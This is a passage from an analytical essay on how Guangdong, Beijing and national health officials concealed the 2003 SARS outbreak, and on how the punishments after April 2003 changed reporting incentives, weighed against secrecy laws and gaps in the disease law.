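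If he is right, the ministry heard within 18 days of the visit to Heyuan, although disease reports normally went up the system only once a month. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) gives a later date, February 8, for Guangdong's report to the central government. The dates can both be correct if the ministry's specialists came in January and the provincial government sent formal notice afterward. If only the later date is correct, the presence of the ministry's team in Guangzhou is hard to explain.

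A new provincial government also took office on January 20 and ordered an investigation at about the same time. Zhang Dejiang, the province's Party secretary, was new as well. The new leaders could have blamed the first two months on their predecessors, which should have made an honest announcement less risky for them than for most officials, but they did not take the opportunity. A year later, the South China Morning Post article *Guangdong's leaders pass muster* described the new governor and Party secretary as an untested pair who at first managed the crisis by clamping down on information.

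### The secret report

Experts from the ministry and the province then investigated cases in Zhongshan, another affected city, and wrote a report marked "top secret," which only top provincial health officials could open. According to Huang, it reached the provincial health bureau on January 27 but went unread for three days because nobody with clearance was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year.

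The claim of a three-day delay comes from John Pomfret of the Washington Post and his medical informants, whom ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes. A select committee of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, which investigated why Hong Kong had so little warning, found that the Guangdong health bureau issued a notice on January 23 with an investigation report on the pneumonia attached. If this was the Zhongshan report, the bureau was circulating it four days before Pomfret's informants said it arrived, and they were wrong. There may also have been two reports. Either way, the silence had already lasted weeks, and three days was a small part of it.

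Accounts of the report's contents conflict too. Huang writes that the report did not mention signs that the disease was considerably contagious or call for rigorous preventive measures. A later TIME retrospective describes a top-secret document that called the disease highly infectious and recommended isolating patients and having staff wear masks, goggles and gloves. The Hong Kong committee's findings favor TIME's version, because they note that the report contained detailed information on infection control. Provincial health officials therefore probably knew by late January how to protect hospital staff.

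By then hospital doctors in several cities, the provincial health bureau, the new provincial leaders and the ministry's experts all knew about the outbreak. Hong Kong's health department and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not receive the report. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss a top-secret matter with other provinces, and a doctor or journalist who spoke about it in public risked prosecution under the state secrets law. When a Beijing hospital admitted northern China's first SARS patient on March 2, the doctors in charge had little information about the disease. Doctors in Inner Mongolia saw their first SARS patient around March 20 and did not diagnose him correctly until early April.

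According to Pomfret, health workers made up nearly half of Guangzhou's patients by the end of February. On February 3 the province required hospitals throughout Guangdong to report cases of atypical pneumonia, using a standard form and definition. Provincial officials were collecting better figures a week before they released any to the public.

### Text messages and press conferences

On February 8 people in Guangzhou began texting one another about a "deadly flu." By evening, talk of bird flu and anthrax had appeared on local websites. Two days later the local media carried a circular that acknowledged the disease and advised people to air their rooms, wash their hands often and disinfect the air with vinegar fumes. Residents of Guangzhou and other cities emptied pharmacies of antibiotics and flu medicine, and vinegar sold out in some cities.

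The provincial health authorities and the Guangzhou city government both spoke to the press on February 11. Provincial officials reported 305 cases and admitted that they had no effective drugs and had only tentatively contained the outbreak. City officials were more reassuring. In the Guangzhou City Government's (2003) account, the director of the city's health bureau reported more than a hundred cases and two deaths in Guangzhou and told people there was "no need to panic." He said so many of the patients were health workers because they had worked in hospitals where staff knew too little about the disease and lacked protective gear. Nobody had caught it, he said, in hospitals that were fully aware of it and took precautions. His explanation was an admission that hospital staff had needed the information the province had kept secret.

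That same day the city declared the illness "comprehensively" under effective control. Its officials may have believed this. On February 12, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) passed on Guangdong's figures, which listed five deaths and six affected cities. Three of the six had no new cases for a week, and new cases were falling in Guangzhou. Two days later, according to WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), the national authorities reported that the outbreak was coming under control.

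The number of cases more than doubled after the press conferences, on either of two counts. Pomfret reported about 900 cases in Guangzhou alone by the end of February. The government's own figure, which it released on March 27, was a little over 800 for the whole province. Officials were receiving standard case reports from every hospital, so they could have noticed the increase.

They tried instead to control what people said. Liu's *Containing SARS* lists a February 11 promise to crack down on merchants profiting from the panic and a February 14 police roundup of people suspected of spreading rumors by text message. Newspapers had a little more freedom for 12 days, until some began to question the government's handling of the outbreak and the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on February 23. Chinese journalists who tried to pursue the story later revealed that a memo had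 ordered them to drop it, according to Nieman Reports.

### Hong Kong's unanswered questions

Hong Kong borders Guangdong, and huge numbers of people cross between them. On February 10, at least six Hong Kong newspapers reported the epidemic. Tse Lai-yin, who ran disease control at Hong Kong's Department of Health, telephoned health officials in Guangdong but could not reach any. She then faxed a letter asking for the number of cases and deaths, the patients' ages, and the disease's symptoms, cause and treatment. Nobody replied to the fax or to her later calls. The SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong* also records that Guangdong did not respond. Her department turned to the Ministry of Health in Beijing, where a senior official promised to look into the matter.

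The episode is weaker evidence about local officials than it appears, because the ministry allowed Guangdong to exchange information directly with Hong Kong on only four diseases: cholera, malaria, viral hepatitis and HIV/AIDS. An official who answered Tse's questions about an unknown pneumonia would have exceeded that permission, regardless of how the answer affected the province's economic growth. Officials could still have referred her to the ministry.

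Doctors in Guangzhou were more helpful. Two microbiologists from the University of Hong Kong arrived on February 11, met the head of a respiratory research center and collected samples from patients. The Hong Kong committee criticized its own government for not using such contacts and for overlooking more than ten local press reports in January.

Staff at Hong Kong's Kwong Wah Hospital had heard informally about the epidemic before an infected doctor from Guangdong came to them for treatment, and the committee gives this as one reason the hospital got through the outbreak unscathed. The doctor had checked into the city's Metropole Hotel on February 21. Other guests caught the virus there and carried it abroad. Guangdong's propaganda bureau imposed its second ban two days after he arrived in Hong Kong, though nothing suggests that its officials knew about him.

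Guangdong concealed the outbreak mostly from the public, not from the health ministry. The ministry had experts in Guangzhou three weeks before the province told the public, and around February 7 the ministry informed WHO and the other provincial health bureaus of the outbreak. It is less clear how honest the province was with the ministry afterward. Reporting that an outbreak exists is easier than reporting every week that it is still growing, and Guangdong officials maintained as late as March 14 that they had no new cases. Huang also does not know what the ministry told the country's leaders. He thinks it safe to assume that the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, informed the vice premier in charge of health, but the leaders gave no explicit order until April 2.

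### Beijing during the National People's Congress

Beijing's first patients fell ill just before the National People's Congress, China's legislature, held its annual session in March 2003. The session was unusually important because it completed a change of leadership. Hu Jintao, the Party's general secretary since November 2002, became president, and Wen Jiabao became premier.

The main source on what happened in the hospitals is Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old physician at the army's No. 301 Hospital. In a signed statement published in TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003), he described what colleagues had told him. Around the time the legislature's session opened, No. 301 admitted an elderly man who seemed to have SARS and sent him to No. 302, an infectious diseases hospital. Doctors there had no experience with the disease, and ten doctors and nurses caught it while treating him. The man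 died within two days, and his wife soon afterward. Ministry of Health officials then called a meeting of hospital leaders, told them that the disease had reached Beijing, and forbade them to publicize it, to ensure stability during the session.

Jiang's account of the meeting is secondhand, but a physician at another Beijing hospital confirmed to TIME that staff had received instructions to keep quiet. If the account is accurate, ministry officials knew in early March that SARS was in the capital, told the heads of hospitals, who needed to protect their staff, and tried to stop the news from going further.

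The city's leaders had more to lose than the doctors did. A panic would have embarrassed them in front of the national leadership and delegates from every province. Lv and colleagues observe that public disorder is most dangerous to a local leader's career at such a time. Huang writes that city authorities feared a disturbance during the session, so they hid the extent of the epidemic from both the Party Center and the public. They continued to do so until April. City officials also refused the ministry's help, apparently because they thought they could manage alone.

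The Beijing city government's alleged deception of the Party Center is the main case of officials misleading their superiors during the outbreak, but the evidence for it is limited. Huang makes the claim without citing a document or witness. ChinaFile lends it some support by reporting that Beijing's Party secretary later criticized himself for supplying late and inaccurate data. But the figures could have been inaccurate without anyone in the city government falsifying them. Military hospitals, for example, withheld their SARS statistics, so even an honest city official would have reported too low a total.

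Other figures were merely late. Liu gives the example of Ningxia, a remote region in the northwest, where a local newspaper reported on April 12 that five members of one extended family had SARS. Three days later, the ministry still did not list Ningxia as an infected area. Local officials could hardly have been hiding the cases, since the newspaper had already reported them.

### The State Council's mistake

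National and provincial officials kept issuing reassurances throughout March and into April. Liu, Nieman Reports, Chan and colleagues, and the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges for China's Political, Social, and Economic Transformation* (2004) record many of them.

| Date in 2003 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | A vice minister of health | Nothing links Hong Kong's outbreak to Guangdong's, which is well under control |
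| March 14 | Guangdong officials | There are no new cases |
| March 18 | National officials | The outbreak is continuing in Guangdong but has not spread elsewhere in China |
| March 25 | Ministry of Health | The ministry has found no recent case in Beijing or anywhere else in China |
| March 27 | National officials | Guangdong has had more than 800 cases, and three people have died in Beijing |
| April 2 | State Council | SARS is already under effective control |
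| April 3 | The health minister | China is safe |

Several of these statements contradict one another within days. On March 18 national officials admitted what Guangdong had just denied, and a week later the ministry denied it again. Huang dates the government's first admission that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong to March 25, the same day as the ministry's denial. These contradictions look more like several offices separately delaying bad news, each with its own idea of what the others had already admitted, than one agreed plan of deception, which would probably have been more consistent.

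On April 2, Premier Wen chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on controlling the disease. The ministers heard a briefing from the Ministry of Health and declared that SARS had "already been brought under effective control." Huang attributes the leaders' misjudgment of the epidemic to deception by lower-level officials.

However, the ministry probably took part in the concealment itself. If Jiang is right, its officials had known about cases in Beijing for a month and had ordered hospitals to keep them quiet. The minister's news conference the next day also suggests this. According to the South China Morning Post's *Guangdong outbreak now 'under control'*, Zhang Wenkang admitted that China had not eliminated the disease and gave a national total of 1,190 cases by the end of March. He was fairly open about the epidemic elsewhere in China but much less so about Beijing.

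Zhang told reporters that there had been 12 cases and three deaths in Beijing. A few days later, Jiang's colleagues at a single military hospital reported 60 patients and seven deaths. The city's announced total was still only 37 cases in mid-April, but on April 20 the government raised it to 339 confirmed cases, with another 402 suspected.

The country's leaders may also have known more than the State Council's declaration implied. On April 6, Michigan Public (2023) recounts, Wen invited foreigners to visit and do business in China and called the government "fully capable of controlling the spread" of SARS. A week later he called the overall situation "grave." His tone may have changed because he had just discovered that his subordinates had misled him, or because he had known for some time and could no longer deny it after TIME published Jiang's statement between the two remarks. The public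 record does not show which happened, so Huang's version is plausible but unproven.

Jiang had first tried to reach a Chinese audience by faxing his statement on April 4 to the main state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station, but neither responded. After TIME published it, WHO pressed for access to the city's hospitals. Its representative in China, Henk Bekedam, told reporters on April 9 that his team had raised with the health minister its concern about "many rumors and no clear answers" (PBS 2003). Doctors told the Washington Post that, the following week, the city government had more than 70 SARS patients moved out of hospitals to hide them from WHO's inspectors. According to ChinaFile, patients were driven around the city in taxis and buses during the inspections.

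The concealment was plainly deliberate, and it was aimed at WHO. It does not show what the city was telling the Party Center at the time. On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned officials not to delay reports or cover up cases. At the same meeting, the committee still declared that prevention and treatment work had achieved "obvious results," as Fewsmith points out in the journal *China Leadership Monitor*.

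### What officials were afraid of

Guangdong's leaders had commercial reasons for silence. The disease reached Guangzhou's hospitals shortly before the New Year holiday, when Chinese families spend heavily on food and travel. The TIME retrospective reports that Zhang Dejiang shut down media coverage because he feared a panic would cut this spending. Huang, citing two American journalists, writes that the provincial government considered the effect on the local economy when it decided whether to go public.

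Neither account quotes Zhang or any other provincial leader about money. TIME cites an anonymous source for a remark Zhang supposedly made to his deputy, but the remark concerns the press. If newspapers would not cover the matter responsibly, he asked, "why should we let them write about it?" The economic motive is therefore what reporters learned or concluded at the time. It deserves more weight than a scholar's later guess, but less than a memo or a recorded order.

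The province had a lot of trade to lose. Guangzhou hosted China's main export fair, and its organizers told MacLean of the New Zealand Herald that the previous spring's fair had brought in 14 percent of the country's export orders for 2002. When the fair opened in April 2003, foreign buyers stayed away, and one hotel popular with them was 80 percent emptier than a year before. The province's leaders would have been right to fear such losses, but silence did not prevent them. By the time the fair opened, the virus had spread abroad and WHO had advised travelers to avoid Guangdong.

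Growth could have mattered to Zhang even if it did not decide promotions at his level. He had won credit for the rapid growth of private business in Zhejiang, his previous province, and had that reputation to protect. The South China Morning Post judged his first year in Guangdong a success largely because the economy was on course to grow by 13 percent. The Party did not necessarily share the newspaper's view, but Zhang kept his post.

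The commercial explanation fits the second press ban, on February 23, less well, because the holiday was over and the outbreak was already public. The legislature was due to meet in early March, and the Jamestown Foundation's *SARS Crisis* cites diplomats and foreign health experts who say that officials in both Guangdong and Beijing followed an old practice of suppressing negative news before such meetings. Provincial leaders may also have resented the criticism that had begun to appear in the newspapers. Concern for order therefore played some part in Guangdong too, though growth seems to have mattered more there in the first weeks.

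In Beijing, concern for order clearly came first. The instruction to the hospitals comes closest to documenting a motive anywhere in the outbreak. The officials who gave it reportedly said they wanted stability during the session, and a second physician confirmed that staff were to keep quiet because of the meeting. Commercial worries appear in Wen's invitation to tourists and investors, but that came in April and from the national government. No comparable evidence exists for the city's leaders. Huang interprets them as fearing a disturbance, which is reasonable because they were in the same city at the same time as the hospital leaders who received the order.

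Huang writes that officials at all levels tend to distort what they tell their superiors because they fear that any mishap in their jurisdiction could keep them from being promoted. This explanation is the most relevant to cadre evaluation but has the least direct support. It is a general claim about how the system works, and Huang quotes no official in Guangdong or Beijing who said that a promotion, an evaluation score or a veto target had influenced a decision about SARS.

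Huang instead emphasized the Party's need to look successful when he testified in May 2003 at a roundtable of the U.S. Congressional-Executive Commission on China, published as *Dangerous Secrets* (2003). He argued that the Party justified its rule by delivering economic and social progress, so officials inflated good figures and suppressed bad ones. This weakened the central government's ability to govern but made the regime look more successful. On this view, a local leader who hid an epidemic could be serving the Party's interests as well as his own, and his behavior would look the same whichever he meant to serve.

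Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist on the same panel, disliked the event's title and its accusing tone. She pointed out that any government would be sensitive to something that threatened both public health and the economy, and that few governments, rich or poor, had been immediately open about the spread of HIV. Her point suggests that leaders can want to play down an epidemic even without the incentives of a Chinese evaluation contract, though it does not excuse the order to the hospitals.

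A Guangdong official anonymously told a reporter that the leadership in Beijing had decided to handle SARS with the main aim of "safeguarding China's international prestige and credibility." If so, provincial officials who kept quiet in March were partly following Beijing's wishes and had less need to consider how the news would affect their own careers.

Some officials also seem to have expected the disease to go away. Hitoshi Oshitani, a WHO epidemiologist who dealt with the Ministry of Health, told TIME that its officials still thought they could cover up the outbreak and that "the disease would be gone in a few weeks." Winter flu outbreaks usually fade in the spring, and an official who believed this outbreak would fade too had little reason to worry about the penalty for hiding it.

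## How punishing concealment changed reporting after April 2003

On April 17, 2003, the Party's top leaders ordered officials to stop hiding SARS. Three days later the Party removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and over the next year it punished thousands of lower officials. Hiding cases became riskier, and reporting improved. But the Party also punished officials for failing to keep the disease out, which gave some of them a new reason to hide cases.

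### Why the April 2 meeting had no such effect

The State Council had already discussed SARS on April 2, but local officials carried on as before. Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS* reports that the meeting accepted the health ministry's assurances and put the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, in charge of prevention and of reporting promptly to WHO, although his ministry had reportedly told Beijing's hospitals to keep quiet. The meeting probably made honest reporting harder, since anyone who announced a new outbreak would now be contradicting the premier.

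Huang, in his account for the Institute of Medicine, stresses that it mattered who issued the order, because local officials wait for the Party, not the government, to show its priorities. The health minister was an ordinary member of the Central Committee, while Beijing's Party secretary, Liu Qi, sat on the Politburo and could ignore him. The April 17 order differed from the April 2 statement in both who issued it and what it said, so this explanation is hard to separate from Fewsmith's.

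Even the April 17 order did not look very threatening at first. The next day the state news agency, Xinhua, announced a new SARS task force headed by Liu Qi, with Zhang Wenkang and the mayor, Meng Xuenong, among his deputies. On the morning of April 20, officials were still telling foreign reporters that Zhang and Meng would speak at that day's press conference, but neither appeared. Fewsmith concludes that the leadership decided at the last minute to dismiss them.

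### What changed in the reporting

The order told leaders at every level to know the true situation and to keep "faithfully reporting to the public on a regular basis," according to the South China Morning Post's *Party leaders in emergency talks on Sars*. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* reported that the leadership also promised to punish officials who falsified or delayed figures. The health ministry then required every province to report each day's cases by noon the next day. It also added SARS to the diseases covered by the infectious disease law. Huang notes that local officials had no legal duty to report SARS until then. Party and government leaders were now accountable for the overall SARS situation in their areas.

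In the reporting decision model, the threats raised the penalty for being caught. The State Council also sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to search records for unreported cases, which made getting caught more likely. Reporting a case may also have become less damaging to officials, because one more case mattered less once every province was publishing a daily figure.

The most famous change was the jump in Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339 on April 20, but the new threats explain little of it. Inter Press Service quotes Gao Qiang, a vice minister of health, as saying that the new figure came from an investigation that top leaders had ordered on April 15, two days before the Standing Committee met.

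Officials announced another 109 cases the next day, according to CIDRAP News' *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases* (2003), and the total had passed 1,100 by April 27. Some of these were earlier cases that officials had not previously counted, and others were new infections. Beijing eventually had 2,521 probable cases, according to the CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*.

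Beijing may not have had an accurate case total to hide. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told Beijing Review (2013) that experts knew the true number of cases in Guangdong but not in Beijing. In late April he asked the city's health bureau to set up a system for collecting figures from every medical facility. Liu Qi reportedly told him that Beijing would have had 100 fewer patients if he had heard Zeng's advice ten days earlier. Beijing Review is a state magazine and Zeng was recalling events from ten years before, but military hospitals had been withholding their figures, which fits his account.

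The leadership also changed who could demand information. Wu Yi, a vice premier, took over the health ministry, and Wang Qishan, a well-connected former banker, became mayor of Beijing. Fewsmith thinks the leadership chose them because they had the standing to make stubborn local bureaucracies cooperate. A joint team for Beijing brought together the ministry and the military. So reporting in the capital could have improved a good deal even if officials had not become more afraid of being caught.

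Outside the capital, the results were mixed. Baopu Liu found that Ningxia's five family cases did not all appear in the national figures until April 24, a week after the order and 12 days after a local newspaper reported them. Top leaders had to repeat their instructions, and on May 11 Premier Wen told officials to stop using "cosmetic procedures" against SARS.

WHO inspectors had a better impression of Guangxi, the region west of Guangdong, where they found no evidence of concealment. Local health officials had recently gone through hospital records and found two clusters of cases from December and January that nobody had previously identified as SARS. This is good evidence of honest reporting, because the officials could easily have left the old files alone. However, admitting to an outbreak that had ended months earlier was also fairly safe.

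### Who was punished, and for what

By May 8, the government had penalized more than 120 officials, and by one estimate the number was close to 1,000 at the end of the month. In March 2004, the Ministry of Supervision announced a final total of 3,798, which AFP reported in *China punishes 3,798 civil servants for negligence during SARS epidemic* (2004).

It is unclear how many of these people had hidden anything. Human Rights Watch described the first hundred or so as health officials fired for underreporting. The Washington Times (2003), citing Xinhua, reported that the government had punished them for covering up the outbreak or failing to stop the virus from spreading. Huang quotes a third description, a "slack" response. The sources also disagree on whether all of them lost their jobs. By the time the total reached 3,798, Xinhua was giving no details of the offenses or penalties.

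Even the charges against Meng were mostly about competence. According to PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003), senior Party officials accused him of failing to gather information, track new infections and trace people who might have caught the disease. An official elsewhere who read this could have concluded that the Party would punish him for managing an outbreak badly, whether or not he reported it.

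The penalties were also less new than the publicity suggested. Fewsmith notes that the authorities had disciplined more than 60 cadres in Hunan during the 1998 floods. His local totals for SARS include 63 officials penalized in Inner Mongolia, 12 in Anhui and 11 in Shandong.

On May 9 the State Council wrote the penalties into law in its regulations on public health emergencies, the *突发公共卫生事件应急条例* (2003). The regulations forbid anyone to conceal, delay or falsify a report, or to tell someone else to do so. In the version amended in 2011, a local health chief who hides an outbreak faces demotion or removal, then expulsion from the civil service if the disease spreads, and prosecution if the act was a crime. A health chief who neglects to control an outbreak faces the same penalties. Hospitals likewise face the same set of punishments for hiding cases as for failing to contain them.

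The regulations' article on concealment covers more senior officials, naming the head of the local government as well as the health chief, while the article on neglect covers only the departments. The regulations also offer rewards to people who report officials for failing in their duties, which should make concealment easier to detect.

County health departments must notify their own government within two hours and the health ministry at the same time. In *Regulating SARS in China* (2005), the legal scholar Chenglin Liu doubted that any of them would be willing to report directly to the ministry. Their budgets and jobs still depended on the county's leaders, who might want time to think before the central government found out.

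### Pledges, quarantines and obedient figures

Many places went further than the regulations. Higher officials made lower ones sign a "responsibility pledge" (*junling zhuang*, originally a soldier's vow to accept punishment if he failed), which held them personally accountable for local SARS cases. Huang criticizes these pledges for ignoring local conditions, such as the state of the hospitals. The Party secretary of Baoji, a city in northwestern China, announced that he would sack district officials if any case appeared in their district, however it had got there.

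The problem with this, under the decision model, is that reporting is the better choice for an official only if D, the loss from being caught, is more than R ÷ (g × q), where R is the loss from reporting. As before, g is the chance that the trouble grows, and q is the chance that superiors then trace the concealment to the official. The probabilities below are invented.

| Situation | g | q | D must be more than |
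|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 17 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 times R |
| Inspectors at work, one isolated case | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 times R |
| Inspectors at work, disease spreading fast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 times R |

If the penalty for being caught is five times the penalty for reporting, the official hides an isolated case before April 17 and reports it afterward, a change due to the inspectors alone. Under the Baoji rule, the official loses the job either way, so D equals R and hiding is the better choice in all three rows. Adding prison for concealment might make D twice as large as R. That would be enough to make officials report honestly in a city where the disease was already widespread, but not enough to make a district report its first case, which is the report that matters most for stopping an epidemic.

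Before anyone signed a pledge, Zeng went to Guangdong with a research team and found that many hospitals were already covering up confirmed cases because staff were afraid of being held responsible for new infections, Beijing Review reports. This is the most direct evidence from the outbreak that blame for infections led people to hide them, although the staff's fear had nothing to do with growth targets or promotion.

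Officials under a pledge could also try to keep the disease out, and many did. Hebei province dug trenches across national highways to block traffic to and from Beijing. Villages set up roadblocks. Authorities quarantined about 30,000 people in Beijing and, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, 10,000 in Nanjing. Until June 2, Shanghai isolated travelers from badly hit regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms. Zeng had concluded in January that people caught SARS only through close contact with patients who had symptoms. Most of those travelers had probably never been near a patient, though a few might have fallen ill later.

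Huang says local officials went to excess because they felt safer being overzealous than looking soft. The burden of quarantine fell mostly on the people confined, while an official who let one infected traveler through could lose his job. Some of these measures probably worked, since the epidemic was fading by late May.

Residents sometimes resisted quarantine measures. In late April villagers in Linzhou, in Henan province, rioted for four days and ransacked a planned quarantine center. Officials there sacked the head of the city's health bureau on May 2, Dawn reported. Local officials evidently still faced the old penalty for disorder as well as the new ones for disease.

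The case counts became suspect again. Huang describes superiors demanding fewer cases, after which the statistics fell. The timing suggests that officials manipulated the figures, but it proves little on its own, because the epidemic was in fact shrinking and leaders may have made their demands after they saw the decline. Baopu Liu reports a more specific allegation, that Shanghai kept its figures low by using a different standard for diagnosing SARS. Officials who narrow the definition of a case can lower the count without hiding any patients, so inspectors looking for missing records would not detect this.

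The April orders did much less about concealment from the public. The May regulations leave it to the health ministry to inform the public or to authorize a province to do so. On the day they took effect, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumors about SARS could be jailed for up to five years. Police investigated 107 cases of SARS "rumors" sent by phone or over the internet. John Clark, writing soon after the epidemic, observed that the authorities loosened their control of the press during the crisis and tightened it again once the danger had passed.

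### What became of the leaders

Five men had led the two local governments and the health ministry during the cover-up. Two of them lost their posts.

| Leader | Post in early 2003 | April 2003 | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Dejiang | Party secretary of Guangdong | Kept his post | Vice premier in 2008, Politburo Standing Committee in 2012 |
| Huang Huahua | Governor of Guangdong | Kept his post | Governor until 2011 |
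| Liu Qi | Party secretary of Beijing | Kept his post and led the SARS task force | Party secretary until 2012, head of the 2008 Olympics organizing committee |
| Meng Xuenong | Mayor of Beijing | Removed | Governor of Shanxi, resigned in 2008 after a mine-waste dam collapsed |
| Zhang Wenkang | Health minister | Removed | Vice chairman of a charitable foundation |

In both places, the Party secretary kept his job. Guangdong's leaders had twice silenced the press, and the virus had spread from their province to the rest of the world, yet neither was removed. The South China Morning Post reported speculation that Zhang Dejiang stayed in office because he had switched his allegiance to Hu Jintao, or because he was too powerful to purge. It also gave the more flattering explanation that WHO and the central government had praised Guangdong for bringing its outbreak under control.

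Guangdong had also told the health ministry about the disease in January. Sparing the province's leaders would make sense if the Party meant to punish officials for misleading their superiors but not for misleading the public. It is harder to explain this way why Liu Qi kept his post, since he reportedly criticized himself for supplying late and inaccurate data.

Zhang Wenkang and Meng lost their posts despite their powerful connections. Zhang had been the personal physician of Jiang Zemin, the previous president, and Meng was loyal to Hu. But connections could help a dismissed official return to power. Fewsmith recalls that Ding Guan'gen lost his post as railways minister in 1988 after a series of train accidents. Ding was a bridge partner of Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, and later ran the Party's propaganda department for a decade. The Jamestown Foundation thought Li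 Changchun, the propaganda chief in 2003, would make the most fitting scapegoat for SARS, but by April 25 he was running the new publicity campaign against the disease.

An ambitious official might have concluded that concealment was dangerous mainly for people whose false figures had embarrassed China abroad, as Zhang Wenkang's had after he gave them to the international press. The official might also have concluded that even these people could recover, since Meng was governing a province within five years.

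The five careers are limited evidence of what officials learned, and nobody seems to have asked officials directly. Each career had other causes, including economic results and patrons, and an official deciding whether to report a case in 2004 could not have known that Zhang Dejiang would one day join the Standing Committee. A county health chief would also have paid more attention to what happened to other county health chiefs, but the later careers of the 3,798 punished civil servants are unknown.

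SARS returned briefly the next winter and infected four people. The Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* found that officials were much more open than a year earlier and announced suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. But they did not report the fourth patient until he had left the hospital, according to AFP, and they detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had first reported the new cases.

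## How much of the concealment career incentives explain

Local officials might have hidden SARS even without cadre evaluations. Chinese law made news of an outbreak a state secret, and the national leadership had its own reasons for wanting to avoid public alarm in March 2003. Career incentives matter only to the extent that they explain something these other causes do not.

If officials concealed the disease to protect their careers, they would likely have done so more where bad news could do their careers more harm, and most of all around politically sensitive dates. They would also likely have taken the most care to hide it from the superiors who decided their promotions.

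### Checking the predictions

Officials in places with a lot to lose did hide the outbreak, but few other places had outbreaks large enough for comparison. Beijing and Guangdong, both rich and prominent, had three-quarters of the mainland's cases by late June, according to *Role of China in the Quest to Define and Control Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Breiman, Evans and colleagues, 2003). Clark blames the provinces' fierce competition for foreign investment, which fits Guangdong. A proper test would need a poor province with a large outbreak in February. Guangxi was poor and open about its old cases, but only after the April orders had made openness safer everywhere.

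Individual cases provide a slightly better test. Jiang Yanyong, who exposed the false figures in Beijing, was a retired surgeon. A former classmate of his, an infectious disease doctor, later said that hundreds of people might have had more accurate information than Jiang and admitted that he should have spoken out himself, according to Chenglin Liu. Gao Yaojie, who spoke out about HIV in Henan, was also retired. Neither had a promotion to lose, but both still risked trouble with the police, and Jiang's risk was especially high because he was an army doctor. Career fears would explain why the people who spoke out were retired, while fear of the secrecy law would not, though two cases are very few.

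The timing of the concealment only partly fits the traditional ban on bad news during important Party and state meetings, which deLisle (2003) describes in *SARS, Greater China, and the Pathologies of Globalization and Transition*. The order to Beijing's hospitals came during the National People's Congress, which met from March 5 to March 18. But Guangdong had already kept quiet for weeks before the Congress was a concern, and the health minister was still announcing 12 cases in Beijing 16 days after it closed. The ban also applies to everyone, including officials with no hope of promotion, so silence during the session is better evidence of what the leadership wanted than of officials' concern for their evaluation scores.

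The prediction that officials would hide bad news from the superiors who control their promotions fits the evidence worst. Health officials in Heyuan reported their cluster to the provincial government on January 2, according to a state news agency timeline that Liu cites, even though Heyuan's leaders depended on the province for their next jobs. The province apparently told the health ministry within three weeks. The clearest concealment was from the public, Hong Kong and WHO, none of which had any say in promotions. Beijing city officials' alleged deception of the Party Center would fit the prediction much better, but the evidence for it is thin.

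Career incentives could reasonably explain hiding an outbreak from the public too, because panic and lost trade damage an official's record. But if the explanation predicts that officials will hide bad news from both superiors and outsiders, evidence about whom they told cannot disprove it.

### Secrecy rules

Regulations under the State Secrets Law made any outbreak of infectious disease a secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorized, announced it. Liu reports that a 1989 ministry notice also prohibited individuals from giving epidemic news to foreign media. These rules applied to junior doctors as well as governors, which explains why people with no targets to meet kept quiet. They also explain why Guangdong could report the disease to the ministry but not to neighboring provinces.

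The habit of secrecy was also older than the grading system described earlier. In January 1988, a hepatitis A epidemic infected at least 30,000 people in Shanghai, and the city government hid the epidemic until it was under control. The authorities disciplined China Daily, an English-language newspaper, for reporting it. The Party issued its guidelines for grading local leaders on measured output that same year, so the guidelines can hardly have caused the concealment.

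Although the secrecy rules made silence the default, officials still had to choose it. The ministry had known about SARS since January and was free to announce it at any time. The rules also did not require anyone to publish a false number or to move patients around Beijing to hide them from WHO's inspectors. When a reporter asked Guangdong's health chief in February why the province had waited nearly three months, the health chief replied that 305 cases were not very many and that the province was releasing the figure only because the disease had caused panic. The reply did not include any claim that the law had forbidden an announcement.

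### The gap in the disease law

The Shanghai epidemic led the National People's Congress to pass China's *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* in 1989. The law sorted diseases into three classes, with plague and cholera in the highest and influenza in the lowest. Atypical pneumonia was in none of them. Officials used this omission as an excuse at least twice, in Guangdong in February and at the ministry's news conference on April 3.

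Liu rejects the excuse because the rules for implementing the law also covered unknown diseases. Those rules, which the State Council approved in 1991, support him less than he suggests. Article 51 requires a local health department that discovers a disease new to its area to act at once, but to inform the local government only "when necessary." Even then, the report goes to the local leaders, who may have the most reason to keep it quiet. Article 36 supports Liu better, because it gives a provincial health department six hours to report an outbreak to the ministry and does not require the disease to be on the list. A cautious official could still have answered that the law as a whole governed only listed diseases.

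The penalties for failing to report a disease were weak. Superiors could discipline hospital staff, but they did not have to. A private doctor whose failure to report helped a disease spread could be fined at most 2,000 yuan.

The missing duty to report probably mattered most in provinces where doctors had barely heard of SARS and had no instruction to look for it. On February 3, Guangdong ordered its hospitals to report cases even though the disease was still unlisted. The ministry could have listed SARS at any time, because Article 3 allowed it to add diseases to the lower two classes simply by announcing them.

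Liu dates that announcement to April 10. If he is right, Beijing hospitals were legally required to report SARS ten days before the official count jumped, and the city reportedly hid patients from WHO during some of that time. Ten days is a short period to judge by, but the legal duty clearly did not produce honest figures by itself.

### Ministry, city and army

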